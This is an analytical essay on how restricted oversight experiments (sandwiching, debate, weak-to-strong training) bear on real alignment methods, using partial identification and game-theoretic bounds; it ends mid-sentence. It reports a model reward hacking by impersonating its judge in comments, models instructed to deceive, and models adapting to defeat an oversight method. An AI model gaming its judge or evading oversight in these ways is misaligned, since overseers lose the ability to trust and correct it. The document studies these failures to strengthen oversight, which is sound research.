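# What oversight experiments in restricted settings can tell us about real alignment methods

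## What is an oversight experiment, and what is simplified to run one?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably even when they know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. The term goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and co-authors, who used it for the problem of training a model well when people can check only a little of what it does. Later work moved the emphasis from supervisors' limited time to their limited ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outdo us at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers have proposed several methods, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using them in production. Almost all the evidence on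 how well they work therefore comes from experiments.

The problem matters because developers steer present models largely by judging their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those scores, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted scores. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a language model that acts as judge. Either way, the model learns to produce what its judge rates highly, which matches doing the task well only as long as the judge can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge to be safe or dangerous to run.

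Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in a model being trained on mathematics problems. The model began inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and its reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell.

### Why a direct test is out of reach

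A system can surpass every human at a task and still be easy to supervise. For example, the rules of Go determine whether a program has won, even if it beats all human players. Supervision is harder for tasks without such a clear test of success. To score an oversight method, a researcher has to compare the verdicts of the overseer, the person or model that supervises, with the correct verdicts. But scalable oversight concerns tasks for which nobody has the correct verdicts. If somebody had them, Kenton and colleagues observe, developers would train on them and would need no cleverer method.

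*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a fuzzy task has none, and competent people may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. But people make systematic errors on others, so a reviewer's approval does not establish that the work is right. Researchers also can't release a powerful system and count the harms, because the first harm might be catastrophic, so they have to rely on proxies. Bowkis and colleagues add that working out what a proxy shows about the real system is itself a fuzzy judgement, which people are liable to get wrong.

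An oversight experiment is a proxy of this kind. The target setting is the real situation that researchers want to draw conclusions about. The experiment takes place in a restricted setting, which changes or removes some features of the target setting so that researchers can score the results.

### Sandwiching

Many of these experiments are based on a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task at which a model's abilities lie between those of two groups of people. The less able group has to supervise the model, and the more able group can check how well the first group did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) credits Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell with a forerunner of the design in 2019.

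Medical advice was her leading example. A large language model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, had learned from far more medical research than any one doctor. It had also learned from outdated and debunked research and a good deal of amateur opinion on social media, and it did not reliably favour the sound material. The question is whether people without medical training can get such a model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. In Bowman and colleagues' version, the participants might try many different prompts and accept only the advice that the model gives consistently and for reasonable-sounding reasons, though this strategy is not guaranteed to work. Once the participants believe they have succeeded, clinicians check whether the advice is appropriate.

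The experts in this design know enough to oversee the task and try in good faith to do so, but they take no part until the end. Their supervision marks the best possible result, though *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) more cautiously calls it an approximate upper bound. The model has most of the knowledge the task needs, but performs well below the experts when simply asked to do it. The non-experts understand what the task is and mean well, but lack some knowledge or skill needed both to do the task and to check it.

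Bowman and colleagues arrange the work in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it behaves as it should. In the outer loop, the experts compare the result with a model trained under their own supervision, the researchers revise the method, and the non-experts start again. The researchers want a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because the target setting has no outer loop.

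The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* spells out the inference from the experiment to the target setting. If a protocol (a fixed procedure by which an overseer gets and uses information from a model) raises non-experts to expert performance, that is evidence that experts using the same protocol could get reliable performance beyond their own. The experiment tests only whether the protocol raises non-experts to expert performance. The gap between a layperson and a doctor may or may not resemble the gap between a doctor and a machine with more medical knowledge than any doctor.

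### The methods on trial

Sandwiching doesn't specify how the non-experts should do their job. One possible method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers, and each tries to win. A less informed overseer, usually called the judge, picks the winner or the correct answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) states the method's underlying assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, a debater does best to avoid any claim that its opponent could expose as false.

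In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a comparison with debate, a single model argues for one answer without an opponent while the judge questions it. The model has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. They intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge depends on one adviser who may be lying. It is harsher than ordinary RLHF, after which a model may well be right more than half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate to beat.

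Unlike debate and consultancy, weak-to-strong training gives the overseer no help in judging answers and relies on the stronger model to do better than the labels it is trained on. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and used it to label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student outperforms the teacher. A strong model trained on correct labels provides a ceiling for how well the student could have done, and the usual score is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes. Researchers hope that the student is already capable of the task, so that even flawed labels are enough to indicate which task is intended.

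### What the experiments change

Few experiments carry out sandwiching in full. Seven restrictions recur in the literature, often several at a time.

| Restriction | What it replaces in the target setting | The overseer's job, compared with the target setting |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Questions that nobody can settle, and the experts who would review the outcome | Usually easier. Questions with agreed answers tend to be crisp. The answers themselves help only the researcher, who uses them for scoring. |
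| Static model (researchers do not train it further during the experiment) | A model that training changes in response to the overseer | Neither clearly. The model cannot learn the overseer's weaknesses, but the overseer cannot retrain the model. |
| AI judge | A human overseer | Often harder, if the judge is a poor reader of arguments. Easier where it already knows the answer. |
| Text hidden from the judge | A human's lack of knowledge and skill beside a superhuman model | Neither clearly. The judge starts with no information, but can rely on verified quotations. |
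| Small weak model as teacher | People who label the work of a stronger model | Probably easier. The student may copy a small model's errors less readily than human ones, and has seen human-level work in its earlier training. |
| Model told to deceive | A model that may or may not be honest | Harder than with an honest model, easier than with a skilled deceiver. |
| Short tasks | Long reports, large programs, extended research | Usually easier, with less to check. Tight limits on time or words can make it harder. |

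Papers often call such settings relaxed, and Bowman and colleagues list two "relaxations", a static model and labels in place of experts. These changes reliably make the researcher's work easier, because they make the experiment cheaper to run or possible at all. They may make the overseer's task harder, although the word "relaxed" suggests the opposite.

Using a static model makes oversight harder in one way and easier in another. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment could only converse with the model, whereas full sandwiching would have let them inspect and fine-tune it. But they also didn't have to oversee an adaptive model, one whose behaviour changes in response to the overseer, and this removed most of the danger of reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues also did not train their models in their 2024 study, and they point out that the theory of debate predicts accurate supervision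 only for debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts.

Replacing human judges with AI models can change an experiment's results more than it might seem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people and AI models debates about little-known technologies and asked them to choose between two statements before and after reading. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy substantially, from 41.3% to 57.6%, though this was still not far above guessing. Most AI judges gained nothing comparable. In the runs where the researchers did not assign the AI judges a prior belief, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain. A judge that is right 85% of the time before the debate has little left to learn from it, so it is a poor substitute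 for an overseer who does not know the answer.

Hiding the text from the judges deals with that problem. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had not read the science-fiction story, and in 91% of the debates they began within five percentage points of even odds. They did, however, receive quotations that the software verified as genuine, and an overseer of superhuman research may not have evidence that reliable. They also could have caught up by reading the story for about half an hour, whereas a gap in reasoning ability might remain however long the overseer reads.

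A model instructed to deceive poses a problem for the overseer that an honest model would not, but how severe the problem is depends on how well the model deceives. When Kenton and colleagues told a model to give wrong answers in their 2026 experiments, it sometimes revealed the instruction in its solution, with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". They call the test relatively mild. Developers have also trained most current models to be honest, which may make them worse at lying.

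Even time and word limits have mixed effects. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer questions on a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, which made a moderately difficult task hard. Kenton and colleagues set a word limit in their 2026 debates to make judging easier. Without it, the model that criticised solutions won nearly every time by writing at length, because the AI judge was biased towards long answers. The judge did better with the limit, but the critic had less room to explain a subtle mistake.

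We also can't tell the net effect of an experiment's restrictions by counting them. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used questions with known answers, AI judges and static models, and on some tasks it also hid an article from the judge. Some of these restrictions help the judge and others hinder it.

### Two claims across the gap

Researchers still draw conclusions about other settings. A bounding claim is a claim that the result in one setting is at least as good, or at least as bad, as it would be in another. Bowman and colleagues come close to making one when they argue that if participants can reliably get the right behaviour out of a static model by conversation alone, the evidence is "nearly as strong" as a success in full sandwiching. They reason that the person and the model would have shown they can reach the right answers together, and that developers could probably use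 those answers to train the model to behave well on its own.

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong models outperformed their weak teachers but, without special techniques, stayed well short of strong models trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. They also suspect that their set-up is easier than the real case, because today's strong models have had little practice at imitating weak ones and have already seen human-level work in pretraining. If they are right, the shortfall is even stronger evidence against relying on the method in the real case.

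## How can evidence that does not settle a question still narrow it?

A bounding claim puts a limit on a result without giving its value. Economists call the study of such limits partial identification. It covers what incomplete data and stated assumptions can establish about a quantity without fixing its value. In 1934 the econometrician Ragnar Frisch derived bounds on the slope of a regression line for researchers who measure the explanatory variable with error. Systematic work began around 1990, much of it by the American economist Charles Manski. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recalls that researchers had until then treated identification as all or nothing, making assumptions strong enough to produce a single number even when they could hardly defend them.

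When evidence does not settle the value of a quantity, researchers can still report the identified set, which contains every value compatible with the data and the assumptions. The quantity is partially identified when this set is larger than a single point but smaller than the full range of logically possible values.

### A protocol tested on 70% of its tasks

In an invented example, a developer wants to know how often an oversight protocol leads to the right verdict. Experts can check the verdict on 70% of the tasks that matter, but nobody can check the other 30%. The protocol succeeds on 80% of the tasks that experts can check.

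Overall success is a weighted average of success on the two kinds of task. If u stands for the unknown success rate on the uncheckable tasks, then

overall success = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × u = 0.56 + 0.3u.

Since u is a proportion, it lies between 0 and 1. Overall success is therefore between 0.56, if the protocol fails on every uncheckable task, and 0.86, if it succeeds on all of them. Every value in this range is possible, so the range is the identified set. Its width, 0.30, is the share of tasks that nobody can check.

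*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives the general formula. The lower bound is the success rate among observed cases times the share of cases observed, and the upper bound adds the entire missing share. These bounds are sharp, which *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) defines as meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions or data. The formula requires an outcome with a minimum and a maximum. If the outcome were a financial loss of unlimited size, the missing cases could shift the average by any amount.

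In a 1990 paper, Manski applied the same reasoning to treatment effects. Suppose researchers want to know the average outcome if every patient took medication. They cannot observe how the patients who had surgery would have fared on it. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the average equals the share of patients who did not receive medication.

The reasoning also applies to experiments on only part of the target population. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, points out that such an experiment partially identifies the result for the whole population even if researchers have no grounds for extrapolating from the participants to anyone else, provided they know what share of the population the participants represent. If the developer knows only that experts can check between 50% and 70% of the tasks, the range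 widens to between 0.40 and 0.90. If the experiment covers none of the target cases, the share is zero and the formula gives a range from 0 to 1. Many oversight experiments are in this position. An experiment with a static model, for example, includes no cases of a model that is adapting to its overseer, so any conclusion about such models must rest on assumptions.

Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. Whatever happens on the uncheckable tasks, a developer who requires 50% overall success can accept the protocol, and one who requires 90% can reject it. Results on the uncheckable tasks could change the decision only if the requirement is between 56% and 86%. A developer who requires 70%, for instance, would need to know whether the protocol succeeds on at least 47% of those tasks.

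In 1954, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys with missing answers, but he later dismissed the values it gave as too large to be useful. Manski answers that researchers who get a wide range from credible assumptions should accept that they can't conclude as much as they would like.

### More data of the same kind

The 80% figure comes from a sample of tasks, so it also has sampling error. If the developer checked 100 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about eight points either way, and the range for overall success widens to roughly 0.50 to 0.92. With 10,000 checked tasks, the margin falls below one point and the range narrows to roughly 0.55 to 0.87. Even an unlimited number of tasks would only narrow it to 0.56 to 0.86, because nobody can check 30% of the tasks in each new batch. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial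 Superintelligence* (2025) makes the same point about missing data in general, that enlarging a sample adds new gaps without filling the existing ones.

In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished sampling error from failure of identification, which is the uncertainty that would remain even if researchers had unlimited observations. The error bars that usually accompany a test score reflect only sampling error, so a very precise score on checkable tasks may leave a great deal of uncertainty about the tasks that matter. Better data would reduce that uncertainty. If experts found a way to check 80% of the tasks instead of 70%, the width of the range of possible scores across all tasks would fall from 0.30 to 0.20.

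A developer might instead ask AI models to judge the uncheckable tasks. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, studied what such reports reveal about the true share of positive cases. Without outside evidence of the models' accuracy, any share from 0 to 1 remains possible, however many models researchers ask and however often. The models may have learned from the same material and make the same mistakes, and the reports alone cannot rule out that they are unrelated to the truth. Assuming that true successes attract at least as many favourable reports as failures does not help, because the two could attract equally many, and the reports would then contain no information.

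Outside evidence of the models' accuracy can narrow the range of possible success rates. Suppose the models call 60% of the uncheckable tasks successes, and are known to recognise at least 90% of true successes and at least 80% of true failures. Then the true success rate on these tasks is at most 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 67%, because a higher rate would have produced more favourable reports. It is at least 50%, because at that rate the models could recognise every true success and mistake at most a fifth of the failures for successes, which gives 60% in total. Overall success would then lie between 71% and 76%, a far narrower range than before. But the developer can measure the models' accuracy only on tasks with known answers, and has to assume that they are as accurate on the rest.

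### What assumptions add and what they cost

The most common assumption about missing data is that they are missing at random, which here means that the protocol succeeds as often on uncheckable tasks as on checkable ones. Then u is 0.8, and overall success is exactly 0.80. The range narrows to a single value only because the developer assumed an answer to the part of the question that the data left open. The more a researcher assumes to reach a conclusion, the less reason others have to believe it, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

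A monotonicity assumption is stronger than assuming nothing but weaker than assuming equality, because it gives only the direction of a difference. The developer might assume that the model does no better on uncheckable tasks than on checkable ones, because tasks whose results experts can't check tend to be harder. Then u is at most 0.8, and the upper bound falls to 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.80. The lower bound stays at 0.56, because the assumption still allows the model to fail every uncheckable task. This assumption is easier to believe than equality, but it could still be false. Some tasks are uncheckable only because checking takes too long, and the model may find them easy.

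Medical researchers make similar assumptions about doses. A trial usually tests only a few doses of a drug, but doctors often find it credible that a higher dose controls the disease at least as well and causes at least as many side effects. If 30% of patients remain ill on a low dose and 10% on a high one, then under this assumption between 10% and 30% would remain ill on any untested dose in between. Manski notes that the assumption may fail if the disease and the side effects interact.

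Several weak assumptions together can narrow the range of possible answers more than any one of them does alone. Manski and Pepper (1998), in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, estimated how much schooling adds to wages. Economists often assume that different groups of people would earn the same on average if they had the same schooling. Manski and Pepper assumed only that one group would earn at least as much on average as another. Alone, this assumption narrowed the range very little, but combined with two other monotonicity assumptions it gave fairly tight bounds.

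Data can contradict some assumptions but not others. No result on the checkable tasks could contradict the assumption that u is at most 0.8, because it concerns only outcomes that nobody observes. Manski calls such assumptions non-refutable. Data can, however, contradict a claim about all the tasks together. If somebody claims that the protocol succeeds on 90% of them, the developer can reject the claim, because the data allow at most 86%. Cooper and colleagues found such a case when they reanalysed a study of bombing campaigns in the Vietnam War. The study relied on an assumption that researchers widely regard as untestable, but the study's own data contradicted it.

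### Comparing two protocols

Suppose that a rival protocol succeeds on 70% of the same checkable tasks. Its overall success is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3v = 0.49 + 0.3v, where v is its unknown success rate on the uncheckable tasks, so it lies between 0.49 and 0.79. The original protocol's advantage is

(0.56 + 0.3u) − (0.49 + 0.3v) = 0.07 + 0.3(u − v).

If the original protocol fails on every uncheckable task and the rival succeeds on all of them, u − v is −1 and the original's advantage is −0.23. In the opposite case, its advantage is +0.37. Although the original leads by ten points on the checkable tasks, the data do not establish which protocol is better, because its overall advantage could be negative or positive.

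Settling the ranking without further assumptions would require more than about 91% of tasks to be checkable. If the checkable share is p, the original's 10-point lead on those tasks adds 0.1p to its overall advantage. In the worst case, it loses the whole of the remaining share, which subtracts 1 − p. The original is certain to be ahead only if 0.1p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must exceed 1 ÷ 1.1. A larger lead lowers the requirement, but even a 30-point lead would settle the ranking only if more than about 77% of tasks were checkable.

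The monotonicity assumption also leaves the ranking open. If neither protocol does better on uncheckable tasks than on checkable ones, u is at most 0.8 and v is at most 0.7, so the original's advantage lies between −0.14 and +0.31. The assumption limits how well each protocol can do on uncheckable tasks, but the ranking depends on how the two compare. If the developer assumes that the original does at least as well as the rival on uncheckable tasks, the advantage is at least 0.07.

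A developer may still be able to choose between the protocols without knowing which is better. Manski favours minimax regret, a rule that selects the option with the smallest worst possible shortfall from the best one available. That shortfall is 0.23 if the developer uses the original protocol for every task and 0.37 if the developer uses the rival. Randomly assigning 62% of tasks to the original and 38% to the rival reduces it to about 0.14.

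The same data can also settle one claim but not another. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) applies identified sets to published AI evaluations, where the uncertainty comes from the choice of scoring rule. One evaluation, AgentDojo, measures how often attacks on AI agents succeed. Under the published rule, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in 20.8% of cases and against GPT-4o-mini in 27.2%. Under another documented rule, the figures were 32.0% and 19.7%, which reverses the order. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under all five rules examined, so the data settle which model did best but not the full ranking.

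### Sensitivity analysis

In sensitivity analysis, researchers gradually relax an assumption they doubt to see when their conclusion no longer holds. The textbook chapter *When Point Identification Fails* explains how this leads to an identified set. For each degree of violation, researchers work out which answers fit the data, and then they combine the answers for every degree they consider plausible.

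In the example, the developer could first assume that each protocol does equally well on both kinds of task, then allow for increasingly large differences in either direction.

| Largest difference allowed between checkable and uncheckable tasks | Overall success of the original protocol | Its advantage over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 10 points | 0.77 to 0.83 | +0.04 to +0.16 |
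| 20 points | 0.74 to 0.86 | −0.02 to +0.22 |
| 30 points | 0.71 to 0.86 | −0.08 to +0.25 |
| No limit | 0.56 to 0.86 | −0.23 to +0.37 |

The ranking holds until the difference reaches about 17 points. At that point, the original could fall to 63% on uncheckable tasks while the rival rises to 87%, which cancels the original's lead. The developer now only has to decide whether a difference of 17 points is plausible, rather than whether the two kinds of task are exactly alike.

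In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2018) used limits of this kind, which they call bounded-variation assumptions, to study laws that allow people to carry guns. They assumed that crime rates could vary only so much across places and years. Under some of these assumptions, they could not tell whether the laws raised or lowered crime. With different assumptions, they found that the laws raised the rates of some crimes and lowered the rates of others.

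Some conclusions lose their support when an assumption is relaxed only a little. Cooper and colleagues reanalysed a study that used randomised encouragement to vote to test whether voting is habit-forming. The study assumed that encouragement could affect people's later voting only by getting them to vote the first time. When Cooper and colleagues allowed even a slight direct effect on later voting, the data no longer supported the study's main claim.

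The method's bounds are sure to contain the true effect only if the limit researchers set is at least as large as the real violation, and they cannot learn from the data how large that is. *Bounding Causal Effects with Leaky Instruments* (Watson, Penn and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem for the same type of assumption, that one variable affects an outcome only through another. If researchers set the limit far too low, no model fits the data and they get no bounds, which at least alerts them to the mistake. If they set it somewhat higher, but still below the real violation, they get narrow bounds that are wrong.

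### Moving a result between settings

The theory of transportability, which the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed, starts from the causes of the differences between two settings rather than from a limit on their size. In *External Validity* (2014), they ask when researchers can use an effect measured by experiment in one population to work out the effect in another, where they can only observe. Scientists usually discuss this problem by listing what might go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that these scientists "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and set out to state the assumptions that would permit the transfer.

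In the main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. They can estimate it by averaging the effects for each age group in Los Angeles, weighted by New York's mix of ages, as long as the same mechanism determines how people of a given age respond in both cities.

The developer could do the same with the length of tasks. Suppose that the protocol succeeds on 90% of short checkable tasks and 60% of long ones, and that two-thirds of the checkable tasks are short, which gives the same 80% as before. If only a third of the uncheckable tasks are short, the expected success rate on them is (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.6), or 70%, and the overall success rate is 0.56 + (0.3 × 0.7), or 77%. This is a single number instead of a range, but it holds only if the protocol succeeds as often on uncheckable tasks as on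 checkable tasks of the same length.

That assumption can fail even when the adjustment looks reasonable. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Skill doesn't affect how anyone responds, but it is correlated with age. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers just acquire the skill earlier, the Los Angeles result applies as it is, and adjusting for skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, some adjustment may be necessary. The skill data look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ. Task length could mislead the developer in the same way if difficulty is what matters and long uncheckable tasks are harder than long checkable ones.

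Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in selection diagrams, which show causes and effects and mark each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. The researchers assume that unmarked mechanisms are the same in both. The result is transportable if the diagram and the available data determine a single answer for the new population. If every mechanism is marked, the experiment contributes nothing, whether the new setting is another city or an unfamiliar environment for an AI agent.

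### Short trials and long-term effects

Economists who want to know a programme's effects decades later face a problem much like that of oversight researchers. A randomised trial seldom runs that long. They may also have survey data that follow people into adulthood, but those people were not assigned to the programme at random. *Identification of Long-Term Treatment Effects via Temporal Links, Observational, and Experimental Data* (Obradović, 2025) works out what the short trial adds to the survey.

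Without an assumption about how short-term outcomes relate to long-term ones, the trial does not narrow the range of long-term effects consistent with the evidence. Obradović proposes two such assumptions. One, called monotonicity, is that people with better short-term outcomes do at least as well on average in the long term. The other is that the programme does not change how short-term outcomes relate to long-term ones. For example, a child with a given test score has the same prospects on average whether or not the programme helped to produce that score. With assumptions of this kind, the trial can narrow the range, though it does not always do so.

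Obradović applied the method to Head Start, a US early-education programme, by combining a short trial that measured children's test scores with a survey that followed children into adulthood. The estimates suggest the programme raised the probability of finishing high school by 2.4% and lowered the probability of involvement in crime by 1.3% to 3.9%. These effects are smaller than those earlier researchers found by comparing siblings.

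If the assumption about the link is false, the trial can make the estimate worse. Its data can only shrink the identified set, and if that set misses the true value, any smaller set inside it is at least as far from the truth. Suppose the oversight protocol's true overall success is 0.65, but a false assumption puts it between 0.71 and 0.86. If further data, read under the same assumption, narrow the range to between 0.75 and 0.80, the answer is more precise but further from the truth. Obradović concludes that economists who cannot justify the link may do better to discard the trial and accept the wider range.

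## When does success or failure in one setting bound another?

Oversight researchers can draw conclusions about a target setting from an experiment only if some assumption links the two, just as economists need one to learn about long-term effects from a short trial. When the overseer's gain is the model's loss, game theory provides such a link, because giving one side more options never reduces the result it can guarantee itself. A researcher who knows which side an experiment has restricted can then work out whether its result is too low or too high.

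### What an overseer can guarantee

Let O be the set of options open to the overseer, such as the protocols it could use and the questions it could ask. Let M be the set of options open to the model, such as the arguments it could make. If the overseer chooses o and the model chooses m, then u(o, m) is the result, for instance the share of tasks on which the overseer reaches the right verdict. Each overseer option has a worst case, which is the result when the model makes the most damaging choice it can. The guaranteed value W is the best of these worst cases:

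W(O, M) = max over o in O of [ min over m in M of u(o, m) ].

Rubinstein (2005), in *Zero Sum Games*, calls a player who chooses this way a maxminimizer and offers two interpretations. The player may be cautious and assume the worst, or may expect the opponent to work out the most damaging reply. Both could apply to an overseer, which may know little about the model or may know that the model is good at finding weak points.

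In an invented example, an overseer can read the model's answers quickly or check their sources. The model can answer plainly or argue persuasively for its answer, right or wrong. The table gives the share of the overseer's verdicts that are correct. When the model answers plainly, checking sources does slightly worse than reading quickly because it takes time away from the rest of the work.

| | Model answers plainly | Model argues persuasively |
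|---|---|---|
| Overseer reads quickly | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Overseer checks sources | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Quick reading has a worst case of 0.3 and checking has a worst case of 0.6, so W is 0.6. Two facts about W hold for any such table, and each takes a line to prove:

- If the overseer gains options, W cannot fall, because every old option is still available and has the same worst case as before.
- If the model gains options, W cannot rise, because no overseer option has a better worst case when the model has more replies to it.

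If the overseer in the example could not check sources, W would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. If instead the model could not argue persuasively, W would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Which results carry over

Suppose a developer counts any value of W below some threshold in the target setting as failure. The implications of an experiment for that setting then depend on whose options the experiment removes.

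| | Model has all its options | Model has fewer options |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer has all its options** | This is the target setting. | Upper bound. Failure carries over to the target, but success does not. |
| **Overseer has fewer options** | Lower bound. Success carries over to the target, but failure does not. | No bound in either direction. |

If an experiment restricts the overseer's options but not the model's, an overseer that succeeds could also succeed in the target setting by using the same strategy. An overseer that fails might have succeeded with the options it lacked. If the experiment instead restricts only the model, an overseer that fails would do no better against an unrestricted model, but one that succeeds might do so only because of the model's restrictions.

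Most oversight experiments restrict both the overseer and the model, so their results can overestimate or underestimate the target's. In the example, an overseer limited to quick reading scores 0.8 against a model limited to plain answers, which is above the target's 0.6. If quick reading scored only 0.5 against plain answers, the experiment's result would be below the target's, which would still be 0.6.

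To get a bound from such an experiment, a researcher has to compare the effects of the two restrictions. With the original figures, restoring the model's persuasive arguments lowers W by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3. Restoring the overseer's checks then raises W by 0.3, to 0.6. The experiment would give a lower bound only if the overseer's gain were at least as large as its loss from facing a freer model. The experiment provides no evidence for this bounding assumption, because neither side had the missing options.

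Two separate experiments would be more informative than one that restricts both sides. Restricting only the overseer gives a W of 0.3 and restricting only the model gives 0.8, so W in the target setting must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. This range is an identified set, and it requires no assumption about which restriction matters more.

Bowman and colleagues restricted both sides by using a static model, which the participants can't retrain and which can't adapt to them. The max-min result therefore can't support their claim that success in this setting is nearly as strong as success in full sandwiching. That claim depends on their separate argument about training the model on the participants' answers.

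### The conditions for a bound

The two inequalities depend on only two conditions. One is that the options are nested, meaning that every option in the smaller set is also in the larger one. A time limit usually satisfies this condition, since an overseer with an hour can stop after five minutes. Replacing a human judge with an AI model does not, because neither judge's set of options contains the other's. The AI model can read a long transcript in seconds, but the human may notice things that it misses.

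The other condition is that a given pair of choices has the same payoff in both settings. Using questions with known answers breaks this condition, because it changes the tasks and not just what each side can do. Sometimes a weaker assumption is enough for failure to carry over, provided that the experiment restricts only the model. If the experiment's tasks are at least as easy for the overseer as the target's, whatever the two sides choose, then every number in the table is at least as high as in the target, and so is W. The researcher would have to argue that the tasks are at least as easy in every case, not only on average.

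Connecting W with observed results also requires optimal play, because W describes the overseer's best choice against the model's most damaging reply, while an experiment records whatever the participants happened to do. Whose mistakes matter depends on the direction of the bound. For a lower bound, the model must be at its most damaging, but the overseer can make mistakes, since a better choice could only raise the guarantee. An upper bound requires the overseer to make the best choice available, though the model can make mistakes. Researchers can't establish an upper bound just by failing to think of a better protocol, because a better protocol may still exist.

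Rubinstein sets his students an exercise that illustrates the gap between optimal and actual play. One player states a 20-digit number and the other wins by repeating it, so in theory the second player can always win. He asks the students which player they would prefer to be and what the model leaves out. An obvious omission is memory, since few people can repeat 20 digits after hearing them once. Similarly, an overseer who could in principle find the flaw in a very long argument may not find it in practice.

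The last condition is that the two sides have opposed interests. Without it, W is still what the overseer can guarantee, but it may poorly predict what will happen. A model with no tendency to mislead its overseer might never choose the damaging reply. Failure under the conditions for an upper bound therefore shows that the overseer has no guarantee of success, but it predicts actual failure only if the model is working against the overseer.

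### Choosing a method by its score

Suppose a developer can choose between two oversight methods. Method A gives the right verdict on 70% of tasks, whichever model it oversees. Method B gives the right verdict on 90% of tasks when it oversees today's model, but on only 40% when it oversees a model trained against it.

With only method A, W is 0.7. Adding method B leaves W at 0.7, because B's worst case is 0.4 and an optimal overseer would ignore it. But a developer who tests both methods on today's model picks B, because it scores 0.9 and A scores 0.7. Once the model has adapted, B scores 0.4, so adding B has lowered the developer's score by 0.3 even though W is unchanged.

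B can still be the better choice. If the model adapts with probability q, B's expected score is 0.9 − 0.5q, which is higher than A's as long as q is below 0.4. A test on today's model shows only that B's worst case is no better than 0.9. It provides no estimate of q or of how far B's score would fall. Adaptation becomes more likely if the developer also uses B's verdicts as the reward in training. Experiments that train models against their overseers can measure how large the drop is in practice.

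The test makes method B look better than it is because of the order of moves. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Her opponent can always make her lose if she has to show her coin first, but she can always win if she sees her opponent's coin first. Rubinstein proves that in games of this kind a player can never guarantee more by committing first than by replying. A researcher who adjusts a method to suit a static model has the advantage of replying. In deployment, a model that learns from the method's verdicts has that advantage instead.

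### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem when they tried to predict the effects of new policies. In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the large statistical models that governments were using for this purpose. Such a model describes how the economy moves from one period to the next:

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) ).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is random disturbance, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare policies, they changed x and kept θ fixed. But θ summarises the decisions of people and firms, who take expected policy into account, so it changes when the government changes λ, the rule it follows.

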